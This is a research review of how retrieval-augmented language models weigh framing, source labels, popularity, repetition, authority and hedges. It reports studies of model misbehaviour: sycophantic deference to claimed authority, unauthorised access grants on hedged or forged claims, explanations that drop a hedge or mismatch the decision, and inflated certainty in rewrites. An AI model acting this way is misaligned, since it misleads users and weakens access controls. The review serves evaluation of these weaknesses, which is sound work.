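The researchers also combined a neutral question with a premise that stressed the facts favouring a wrong answer. Such a premise resembles a slanted passage more closely than a slanted question does, and it did less harm. Mistral 7B scored 85.2% with only a misleading premise, 27.5% with only a slanted question and 35.2% with both. Llama 3.1 70B's scores were much closer, at 67.4%, 61.0% and 58.9%. In the published legal example, however, the question with the misleading premise still names the correct category, which may have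 helped.

Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a question correctly. On yes-no questions, no model did so for any case. This measure is strict, since each case had about 63 yes-no versions and one error was enough to fail. Some versions, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", are also awkward to answer with one word. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to current search assistants that reason before they answer.

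In RAG, the question's framing changes which passages the retriever returns, as the searches for opinions on ChatGPT showed, and it can also change what the model concludes from them.

### How people judge framed claims

People are susceptible to framing, so separating facts from framing perfectly may be a higher standard than human readers meet. De Lima and colleagues collected 2,400 judgements of claims from their dataset, half of them true and half false. Participants saw each claim in its original wording or in one of the five frames and decided whether it was accurate, without looking anything up. They leaned towards belief, accepting the claim in 1,505 of the 2,400 judgements.

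Framing affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038, the probability of differences at least this large if framing had no effect). It had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = 0.23). This is weak evidence that framing matters more for false claims, because one result below the usual 0.05 threshold and one above it don't establish that the two effects differ. The 0.038 result also would not pass a standard correction for running two tests.

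People who knew a topic well were more confident and worse at rejecting false claims about it. They accepted 66% of these claims even in the original wording, and framing affected judgments only when familiarity was high. The participants judged single sentences without evidence, whereas the models in the decision and reviewer experiments had a full description of the case or paper. The results therefore can't show whether people or models are better at separating facts from framing.

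### What the designs establish together

None of these model experiments runs the full test on retrieved passages. Each lacks at least one part of it.

| Experiment | Retrieved text | Same facts in each version | Paraphrase control | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 treatments | Yes | No | No | Similarity to source articles |
| Stereotypes | Yes | No, but none that settle the question | No | Choice of answer |
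| Decisions | No | Mostly | Yes | Choice between two options |
| AI reviewers | No | Mostly | No, but opposite rewrites | Review scores |
| Question framing | No | Yes | No, but neutral questions | Correct answers |

In both the decision and reviewer experiments, judgements shifted when the rewrite changed which values or results stood out. Vivid descriptions and complex sentences had little effect beyond that of rewriting itself, much as changes of style rarely helped a web page win in ConflictingQA. Selective emphasis is harder to ignore than an adjective, because the model would have to notice what the text plays down and give it more weight.

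A model that reads a one-sided retrieved passage probably has the same difficulty, although these experiments do not test this directly. The risk should be greatest when the question leaves room for judgement, as in "Is chamomile tea worth trying?", and smaller when the passage states a definite answer, as in "How many minutes sooner did they fall asleep?" Instructing the decision models or the newer reviewers to be objective does not reliably fix the problem.

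## Do popularity, authority and repetition change the answer?

A language model's answer can change when a page includes a statement that many people agree, carries a respected publisher's name, or makes a claim that also appears on several other pages. These features can make the page look well supported without adding evidence. The response to repetition is the hardest to defend, because a duplicated passage shifts models' answers almost as much as a passage from a second source.

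### What each cue is worth

The table applies four such cues to the question about chamomile tea.

| Cue | Example | What it should add |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed popularity | "Millions already know that chamomile tea helps you sleep." | Almost nothing if nobody counted |
| Source label | A medical journal's name above the plain passage | Extra weight for that passage, if the journal checks what it prints |
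| Agreement between sources | Three separate trials that each find a benefit | The full weight of each trial |
| Repetition | The plain passage and its copy | Nothing beyond the first passage |

Agreement and repetition look much the same in a prompt but differ greatly in value. By the log-odds standard, each independent source multiplies the odds on a claim by its likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1, and each source is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources then give

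1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

or odds of 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If two of the sources merely copied the other one, only the original counts, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

Many real pages fall somewhere in between, because a writer may copy a claim or may check it. Suppose a second website copies the first with probability c. Otherwise it looks into the matter itself, and reports the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Given the first report, the likelihood ratio of the second is

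[c + (1 − c) × 0.6] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.2]

The second report's likelihood ratio is 3 if the site never copies and 1 if it always does. An even chance of copying (c = 0.5) removes most of the report's value, because the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and the two reports together give odds of 4 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

With the prior and likelihood ratios assumed earlier, the plain and contrary passages about chamomile cancel, leaving a 10% chance that the tea works. A model that counted the plain, copy and crowd passages as three separate trials would instead multiply the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼, or 16, and get 64%.

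### Source labels on invented facts

Testing whether a label alone changes an answer requires two equally believable passages about something the model can't already know. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built such passages from 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities. They made 7,440 conflict pairs by changing one attribute at a time, such as a company's headquarters. In one pair, two tables describe a woman called Sarah Kim and differ only in her date of birth. Without labels, models chose the altered values about as often as the originals.

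The sources were fictional too, so that a model's knowledge of a particular newspaper could not affect the result. There were four types: government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private individuals with ordinary names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received both tables and chose between answers A and B. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

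Many of these models lean towards whichever table comes first or second. Schuster and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and measured how much the labels changed the answer:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose two tables give different dates of birth for Sarah Kim, and a model assigns the date in table A a probability of 55% when neither table has a label. If that probability rises to 70% when table A is labelled with the registry's name and table B with a username, the source preference is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability. Averaging the shift over all pairs gives the model's preference for one type of source over another.

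All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available", whatever the type of source. When both tables had sources, the models broadly agreed on an order, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The order held when the researchers reworded the instructions or drew less attention to the sources.

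All the models also tended to adopt the answer from the source with the larger audience. Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving one newspaper a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and its rival one of 25,000 to 600,000, and did the same with follower counts for social media users. The effect disappeared when the same figures appeared as article IDs instead of circulation, so large numbers alone did not cause it. Most models leaned only slightly towards people with academic titles, older people and women, and towards newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question.

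Chiang and Lee found no significant average effect from swapping Wikipedia and WordPress addresses, but their documents differed from those Schuster and colleagues used. Chiang and Lee's documents argued for opposite conclusions in different words, so a model could use the text as well as the address to choose between them. The tables about Sarah Kim are identical except for one value, so the label is the only basis for choosing. Schuster and colleagues also measured probabilities, which can change without changing the answer. Their results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its likely size in a search assistant.

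Source preferences can still have a large effect when the sources are real. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) reports that these preferences can outweigh content when models select information, and that they persist when a prompt tells the model to avoid them. The paper traces a left-leaning skew in the models' news recommendations to higher trust in certain sources rather than to the articles themselves.

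### Forced choices and stated trust

Forcing the models to choose A or B might have produced the preferences, so Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the right choice when neither table has a label, since nothing in the prompt favours either one. Eight of the 13 models still gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59.4%. Adding sources made little difference to most models. The order of preference stayed the same in 11 of the 13, so the forced choice did not create it.

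Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to learn how it behaves. The researchers asked each model to compare 15 pairs of source types, using direct questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?", for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of a significant preference in the model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, adopted answers from younger people more often than answers from older people, but rated older people as more credible when asked.

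*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when the prompt described how each had performed, the models tended to delegate the prediction to the algorithm, even if the experts had done better. Smaller models showed the mismatch more often.

### Authority behind a wrong answer

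In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters medical questions along with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, credited to people with different levels of expertise. The higher the person's apparent authority, the more the hint swayed the models, although no prompt had told them how to rank the people. Step-by-step reasoning only partly reversed the effect.

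Joswin and colleagues also looked for signs of the correct answer in the models' internal activations. These signs weakened late in processing, and more so when the hint came from someone of higher status. They conclude that authority overwrites the model's knowledge instead of just changing what it writes. If so, a request to "answer honestly" might not help much, because the model no longer has the correct answer to report. They tested only small models, so larger ones may work differently.

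More reasoning does not reliably protect against false authority either. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models that reason at length before judging which of two answers is better, with an unwarranted claim of authority attached to the wrong answer. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the models had to pick the answer people prefer, but they were more susceptible on factual tasks. The paper suggests that models defer more to claimed expertise when the content is technical. Users are also least able to spot errors in technical content.

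### A duplicate against a second source

In one experiment, Schuster and colleagues compared repetition with real agreement. They set one government source, the type that models had ranked highest, against social media users, the type ranked lowest, and presented the social media side in three ways. The table gives the average change in source preference compared with a single social media table.

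| Social media side | Extra source? | Extra text? | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | Yes | Yes | 33.9 |
| One table with both usernames in its heading | Yes | No | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | No | Yes | 30.0 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, even if one user had supplied both copies. When two users shared a single table, the models kept to the government's answer. This is nearly the opposite of how a model that counted sources would behave. It would ignore a second table from the same user and respond equally to two users whether they had separate tables or shared one heading.

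A 30-point shift from an even split moves the odds from even to 4 to 1, but an exact copy should leave the odds unchanged. Even two copies of a table marked "No source available" usually beat one table with a named source, reversing the original preference for named sources.

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to people who have seen or heard it before, sometimes even when they know the source is poor. The model's mistake may not have the same cause, since a second copy may simply add more text supporting one answer to the context.

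Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of each source and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference.

### Training a model to discount copies

Since the instruction fell short, the researchers trained a model to give the same answer with and without the copy. They used two versions of Gemma 3 4B. The "teacher" stayed fixed, while training adjusted the "student". For each conflict, the student received the two tables once in their original form and once with either table repeated. Training then reduced this quantity:

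loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on original, student on original) + 0.8 × D(teacher on original, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term discourages the student from changing its answers when nothing is repeated. The second pushes its answers on repeated tables towards those the teacher gave before the repetition.

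The 1,500 training examples covered 12 entities and used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers then tested the student on the other 361 entities with government and social media sources, and added the instruction to consider credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Original preference for government, before | After |
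|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the student kept 72.5% of the original preference. In the comparison with social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government grew. That preference started at only 3.4 points in this model, so even a mild response to repetition could have reversed it.

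The method preserves whatever preferences the teacher has, including unreasonable ones. It could also make a model discount real corroboration. The trained model responded more similarly to two users in separate tables and two users in one heading, which is an improvement if both presentations add equally little evidence. But reports from independent witnesses normally reach a RAG system in separate passages, and a model that had learned to ignore repeated content in general would lose their evidence too. Schuster and colleagues did not test independent reports in different words. They note that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in their setting, whereas in a real collection copies are harder to recognise and sometimes should not be removed.

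### Paraphrases and distinct documents

The tables in that experiment were exact copies, but real websites usually reword what they copy. Naphade tested this more realistic case with GroupQA, his extension of ConflictingQA. It has 15,058 web documents and 1,635 questions on 95 topics, from volcanology to constitutional law. As in ConflictingQA, the models received only the most relevant paragraph of each document, without its URL or date.

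For 200 of the questions, he first recorded the model's answer without documents, then supplied documents that all opposed it. These came from different pages in the "distinct" condition and were reworded versions of a single page in the "paraphrased" condition. The table gives the share of answers that changed and, for those, the average number of documents needed to change them.

| Model | Changed, distinct | Changed, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
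|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases of one page changed models' answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often than separate pages did. By the log-odds standard, separate pages should have more effect, since only they can bring new evidence. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as consensus. His result agrees with the earlier finding that adding two paraphrases of one sentence made GPT-4 far less likely to keep the answer it had learned.

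The last two columns complicate this conclusion because paraphrases changed more answers but needed more documents on average to do so. The average covers only answers that changed, so it would be higher for paraphrases if they eventually changed some answers that separate pages never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, Naphade reports that separate pages were more effective when the model had one or two documents, and that paraphrases overtook them as more were added. A system that retrieves only two passages may therefore be less susceptible to paraphrases than one that retrieves ten.

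The comparison may also have been uneven. Naphade allowed up to ten documents, but GroupQA has on average fewer than five on each side of a question, while a language model can produce as many paraphrases as the experiment needs. If the experiment often ran out of separate pages, part of the advantage of paraphrasing came from the number of documents rather than from repetition. With just one document, nothing has been repeated yet, so any difference must come from which page the experiment used or how the rewrite changed it.

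Models changed their answers much less often when Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side than when the context had no opposing document. For Llama 3.1 70B, further paraphrases also lost their effect sooner, and separate pages had comparatively more influence. The smaller models did not show this pattern consistently, and paraphrases sometimes still influenced them more than separate pages did. The protective effect of an opposing document gives a developer another reason to keep the contrary chamomile passage in the prompt.

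The order of the documents had a small effect by comparison. With one document for and one against, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document that confirmed it came first. Asking for reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, but this was a weak test. The model reasoned only after giving an initial response, so the reasoning may simply have justified that response.

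### Does size make a model harder to move?

Naphade also concludes that larger models change their answers less in response to documents. His measure, "plasticity", is the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" over n questions:

plasticity = (1/n) × Σ | P(yes | question, documents) − P(yes | question) |

He reports 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1 8B, a tenfold difference, but these figures don't appear to match the definition. The average probability of "yes" rose from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama (a difference of 0.007) and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek (0.078). The reported values therefore look like differences between averages, in which a rise on one question cancels a fall on another. The definition prevents this by taking the absolute value of each change first.

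The model's changed answers support the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B changed 12.1% of its answers when given documents. If the average absolute change were really 0.0074, the probability of "yes" on those questions could have moved by at most 0.0074 / 0.121, or about 0.06, on average. A shift that small could change those answers only if nearly all of the probabilities had started close to 0.5.

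A separate analysis of ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 100 questions, produced this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

plasticity = 0.180 × x^(−0.097)

The curve gives about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Both values are far above the two reported for individual models, and the decline between them is about a fifth rather than tenfold. Size explained a little under half of the variation (R² = 0.472). Size also had little effect in the table of changed answers, where distinct opposing documents changed 67.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and 62.9% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. GroupQA therefore supports at most a modest effect of size.

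### Popularity labels on products

Claims of popularity are most common in shopping, and a model that recommends products works much like a RAG system, since both choose among texts in a prompt. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a shopper's requirements and about five products. One product met every requirement, and the others each missed a secondary one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then added a line to one of the worse products saying it had more than 10,000 sales in the past month. The table gives the percentage of 200 cases in which each model chose the best product.

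| Model | No popularity label | Label on a worse product | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 62.5 | −24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 55.5 | −28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 66.5 | −19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 | 71.0 | −18.5 |

The paper reports a drop of 24.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, but its accuracy figures differ by 28.5. These are large losses for one short sentence, but their exact sizes are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on shopping without an added label ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% between experiments.

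The effect of authority depended on the setting. A false attribution to a famous brand lowered shopping accuracy by 5.5 to 10 points. When the models chose among scientific papers, adding a prestigious affiliation such as Google DeepMind or MIT to a weaker paper lowered accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o and 38 points for Gemini 3 Pro. A claim of 12,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use to mark projects they like, lowered accuracy by 8 to 25.5 points.

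Tang and colleagues made the options close in quality, since a model can easily reject a product that is obviously worse. They tested the effect of this choice with GPT-4o in a recruitment task where the best candidate met three criteria. When the other candidates met two, a false endorsement from an authority lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. When they met only one, accuracy barely changed, from 98.5% to 99.0%. Labels may matter most in close decisions, but the researchers did not repeat the test with popularity labels or other models. In the shopping task, the popularity label lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points without a warning about bias and by 8.5 points with one.

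A shopper with no strong requirements could sensibly consider sales, because a product that thousands of people buy each month is probably real and unlikely to be hopelessly defective. In this experiment, though, the shopper had stated requirements and another product met all of them. The models also couldn't check the sales figure, which a seller can easily make up.

### Claims from the user

The user of a RAG system is also a source, and their claims can conflict with the retrieved text. For example, a user might write that a medicine is safe in pregnancy when a retrieved leaflet contradicts this. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that six widely used models tended to favour a user's claims over a conflicting database, even when the user was wrong. The researchers propose finding the conflicting sentences, assessing the credibility of the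 paragraphs they come from, and adding the result to the query.

A larger study, *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared 27 models and found instead that most relied more on documents than on users. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this tendency. The two studies used different models and tasks, so each result may hold in its own setting, but together they rule out the general claim that language models rely more on the user than on the database.

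Labels may also affect models differently from real roles in a conversation. When Schuster and colleagues marked one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant", smaller models generally adopted the "AI Assistant" version and larger ones the "User" version. Gemma models of all sizes adopted the "User" version.

Whether a model should trust the user over a document depends on what the claim is about. Users are usually the best source on their own symptoms, budget or location, and a database record of these may be out of date. They have no such advantage on whether a drug is safe. A model that always ranked one source above the other would therefore get one of these kinds of claim wrong.

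### Human and machine authors

Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, so developers might want to tell a model who wrote each passage. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested how such labels affect an early GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in experiments first published with four co-authors. Each prompt contained ten passages, one of which held the answer, and instructions to give a short answer with citations. Each passage had a label identifying its writer as a human or a language model.

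One experiment used questions from Natural Questions and passages written only by people, and varied only the labels. The table gives citation precision (the share of cited passages that contained the answer) and the share of correct answers.

| Model | Labels | Citation precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answer passage "human", others "LLM" | 57.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer passage "LLM", others "human" | 45.7% | 78.4% |
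| GPT-4 | Answer passage "human", others "LLM" | 69.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | Answer passage "LLM", others "human" | 65.8% | 79.4% |

All three models more readily cited passages labeled as written by a person, even when a language model had reworded every passage. Across the experiments, labels changed the quality of citations by 3% to 18%. They had no consistent effect on whether the answers were correct, probably because only one passage contained the answer and none contradicted it.

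Abolghasemi suggests that this may be relevant to earlier reports that language models favour machine-written text. Those studies compared unlabelled passages, so a model could have responded to writing style while responding differently to a stated author. The prompt in these experiments also stated that some passages came from a language model, which the models may have treated as a warning. A label that a developer adds only to inform can change which pages a system cites, and therefore which pages its users visit.

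### When following a cue is reasonable

A cue deserves weight if it is less likely to appear beside a false claim than a true one. A civil registry records births and would normally have Sarah Kim's right, so models were right to favour it over an anonymous account. The experiment can't establish how much more weight the registry deserves, because the agencies are fictional and have no known error rates. A general ranking of sources also fails when the topic changes. Schuster and colleagues mention a classic study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although most models would rank a newspaper above an individual. Institutions can also be wrong because of political pressure or lobbying, or because they leave out the people a decision affects.

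How easily someone can fake the cue also matters. A search system records the address of each page it fetches, so it can attach a reliable label with the site's name. It has no such record to support a claim inside the page, such as "leading doctors agree" or "12,000 sold". If the prompt presents both the same way, a model can't distinguish a fact recorded by the system from a claim by an advertiser. Even a correct address identifies only the publisher, and a reputable newspaper may be repeating someone else's press release.

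Agreement between sources needs the most care because it can be the strongest of these cues or worth nothing. Following the majority makes sense when the sources are independent and each is right more often than wrong. Matching figures such as "120 adults" and "nine minutes" suggest that several pages describe the same trial, while different sample sizes or results suggest separate trials.

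## What happens to "may", "probably" and "reportedly" on the way to the answer?

A hedge usually survives the search step, because the basic pipeline copies the passage's words into the prompt. It is more likely to be lost when a language model acts on the claim or restates it. In many tests, models give less weight to claims qualified by "may" or "probably", but they often ignore "reportedly". When they rewrite a sentence, most models raise its certainty more often than they lower it. Some hedges disappear before anyone asks a question, when software condenses the source.

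### Hedges in the search step

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how far a hedge moves a sentence's embedding. The sentences are about a fictional employee, Alice, whose access to a computer system can be viewer, editor, admin or owner. The table gives each sentence's cosine similarity to the unhedged claim "Alice's clearance is admin", computed with the small encoder BGE-small.

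| Version of the claim | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Flat claim credited to a speaker | 0.95 |
| With "might" | 0.92 |
| With "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| With "probably" | 0.91 |
| Flat claim in other words | 0.90 |
| With "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| Alice is a viewer | 0.86 |
| Alice is not an admin | 0.78 |
| With "but never verified" | 0.73 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

Adding "probably" to a claim changes the similarity score no more than rewording the claim does, and much less than adding "not". Whether a passage is cautious or confident should therefore have little effect on how a dense retriever ranks it against others on the same subject.

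The embedding does contain the hedge, however. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an embedding e by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above zero:

hedged if w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b > 0

The probe separated hedged from flat claims perfectly, even for names that were not in its training data. Cosine similarity compares all the numbers in two vectors, so a difference along one direction barely affects it, whereas the probe can put all its weight on that direction. The perfect score is less impressive because the probe apparently had to recognise only a short list of familiar phrases beside new names. Nobody has shown that it would work on ordinary web pages, where writers hedge in many other ways.

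### How models read a hedged claim

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that words of certainty strongly affected older models' accuracy, which was lower on average after confident phrases than after doubtful ones. They asked trivia questions and began the model's answer with one of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's" or "Wikipedia says it's". GPT-3 named 14% of capital cities correctly after "We realize it's" and all of them after many other phrases. Across four sets of questions, it answered an average of 47% correctly after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed confidence. GPT-4 had a smaller gap in the same direction on one of the sets, with 82.2% correct after doubtful phrases and 79.3% after confident ones.

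Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating their training data. In one popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear with answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty with questions. These experiments did not test whether a model gives less weight to a hedged claim, because the phrases introduced an answer that the model had to supply.

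Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested belief more directly. They stated a false alternative to each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways, from "The capital of France might be London" to "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London". After each statement, they asked the model separately whether the true answer was right and whether the false one was. For each of 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, they analysed only the facts that the model knew. They measured the share of clear answers that agreed with the false statement, which is 1 minus the memorization ratio.

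Statements with "might" and reports of someone's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", persuaded the models less than other forms. Appeals to authority, formal language and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" persuaded them more. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked among the more persuasive forms, but this may not be an error, because a user who writes "suppose" may want the model to play along. Unattributed hearsay ("I've heard that …") was in neither group. The researchers compared how the 19 forms ranked across models, so the result shows which forms tend to persuade more, but not by how much.

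Kwon examined what a model does when a hedged claim is its only basis for a decision. The model had to grant or deny Alice's requests, or escalate them to someone else if it could not determine her clearance. A note in the prompt said she was an admin, but she was a viewer. The table gives the rate of unauthorised grants for each version of the note. Given the mix of requests, a rate of 0.81 amounts to full acceptance of the false claim.

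| Note about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat claim, "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat claim, forged "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
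| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kwon concludes that the models respond to how confidently a claim is worded, not to its source. There is good evidence that naming an ordinary user as the source gives little protection, since only Haiku became clearly more cautious. The evidence that authority adds nothing is weaker. The models already accepted the flat claim every time, so attributing it to a "system of record" could not have raised the rate. This may explain why Kwon saw no effect from authority, while Du and colleagues found it persuasive and source labels affected the choice between two conflicting tables about Sarah Kim.

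"Reportedly" is one of several expressions that indicate where information came from, and models responded to them inconsistently. In a further test, "sources say" produced as many unauthorised grants as a flat claim on all three models, while "I heard" produced none from Sonnet and the maximum number from Llama. GPT-5.4 was the most cautious model, with an average rate of 0.05 across three kinds of hearsay, compared with 0.41 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

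The models' explanations suggest two reasons why they granted access based on claims hedged with "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty in the 19 grants that Kwon examined, and sometimes rewrote "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet noted in 18 of 19 grants that the claim was unverified, but granted access anyway. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, but they suggest that a hedge can appear in an answer without affecting its recommendation.

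Accepting a second-hand report can be reasonable. Journalists use "reportedly" for information from other news outlets, which is often correct. The word marks a claim as second-hand, not as improbable. By the log-odds standard, a second-hand report deserves some weight, but less than a checked record. Whether it is enough to act on depends on how much harm an error would do, so a system that controls access should need stronger evidence than one that suggests restaurants.

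Kwon also ruled out the simpler explanation that the models tend to say yes. When Alice was an admin but the note called her a viewer, three models wrongly denied her requests every time. Adding "probably" or "rumor has it" to the note stopped Sonnet and Llama from doing this, but not GPT-4o mini.

Hedges had less effect in a second task, where the model approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. "Probably" lowered the rate of wrong approvals from 0.38 to 0.05 for Haiku, but only to 0.33 for Sonnet. It did not lower the rate for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Haiku and Sonnet had both completely discounted claims hedged with "probably" in the access task, so a model's response to a hedge in one task does not reliably predict its response in another.

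Kwon is an independent researcher, and the scenarios are small and invented. With the temperature at 0, each rate is a count over a few dozen decisions, often with the same result for every model. The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often in deployed systems.

### Rewriting a claim in the answer

A model that has read a hedge correctly must still carry it into the answer. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often rewriting changes a claim's certainty. If c(x) is the certainty a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between an original text xₒ and a model's version xₘ is

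δ = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. For example, δ is positive if the hedged chamomile passage's claim that the tea "may have helped people fall asleep sooner" becomes "helped people fall asleep sooner". If 30 of 100 rewrites are more certain than their originals and 15 are less certain, the distortion is 45%, and increases outnumber decreases by 2 to 1.

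The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini both texts without saying which was the original and asked it to judge, on a five-point scale, which expressed more certainty. They compared the texts directly because existing programs that score each text separately missed small differences. They repeated each comparison with the texts in the opposite order and counted contradictory verdicts as no change.

Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the original.

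| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

In one radiology report, a lung disease was a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause. In news-style rewrites, Claude and Gemini often used stronger verbs such as "discovered". News style may call for such verbs, but the same judge found changed certainty in only 23.9% of the news sentences journalists had written about the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and different aims.

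Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Part of the overall pattern is unavoidable, because a very cautious sentence has more room to become confident than to become more cautious. That cannot explain all of it, because the models also strengthened cautious sentences more often than they weakened confident ones.

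Larger models did not reliably distort claims less. In news-style rewriting, the distortion rate was lower for Claude Opus 4.7 (55.7%) than for Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.8%), but slightly higher for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4 nano. Two-thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the claim less certain, so not every model tends to exaggerate.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology reports and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of sentences expressing more certainty than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A research system goes through a similar sequence when it summarises pages, summarises those summaries and then writes a report.

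These percentages depend on judgements that people often disagree about. In a check of 240 pairs of texts, 129 annotators had an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated with the annotators' average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for average opinion, but the exact share of distorted sentences is uncertain. The lean towards greater certainty is harder to dismiss, because random errors would increase and decrease certainty about equally often.

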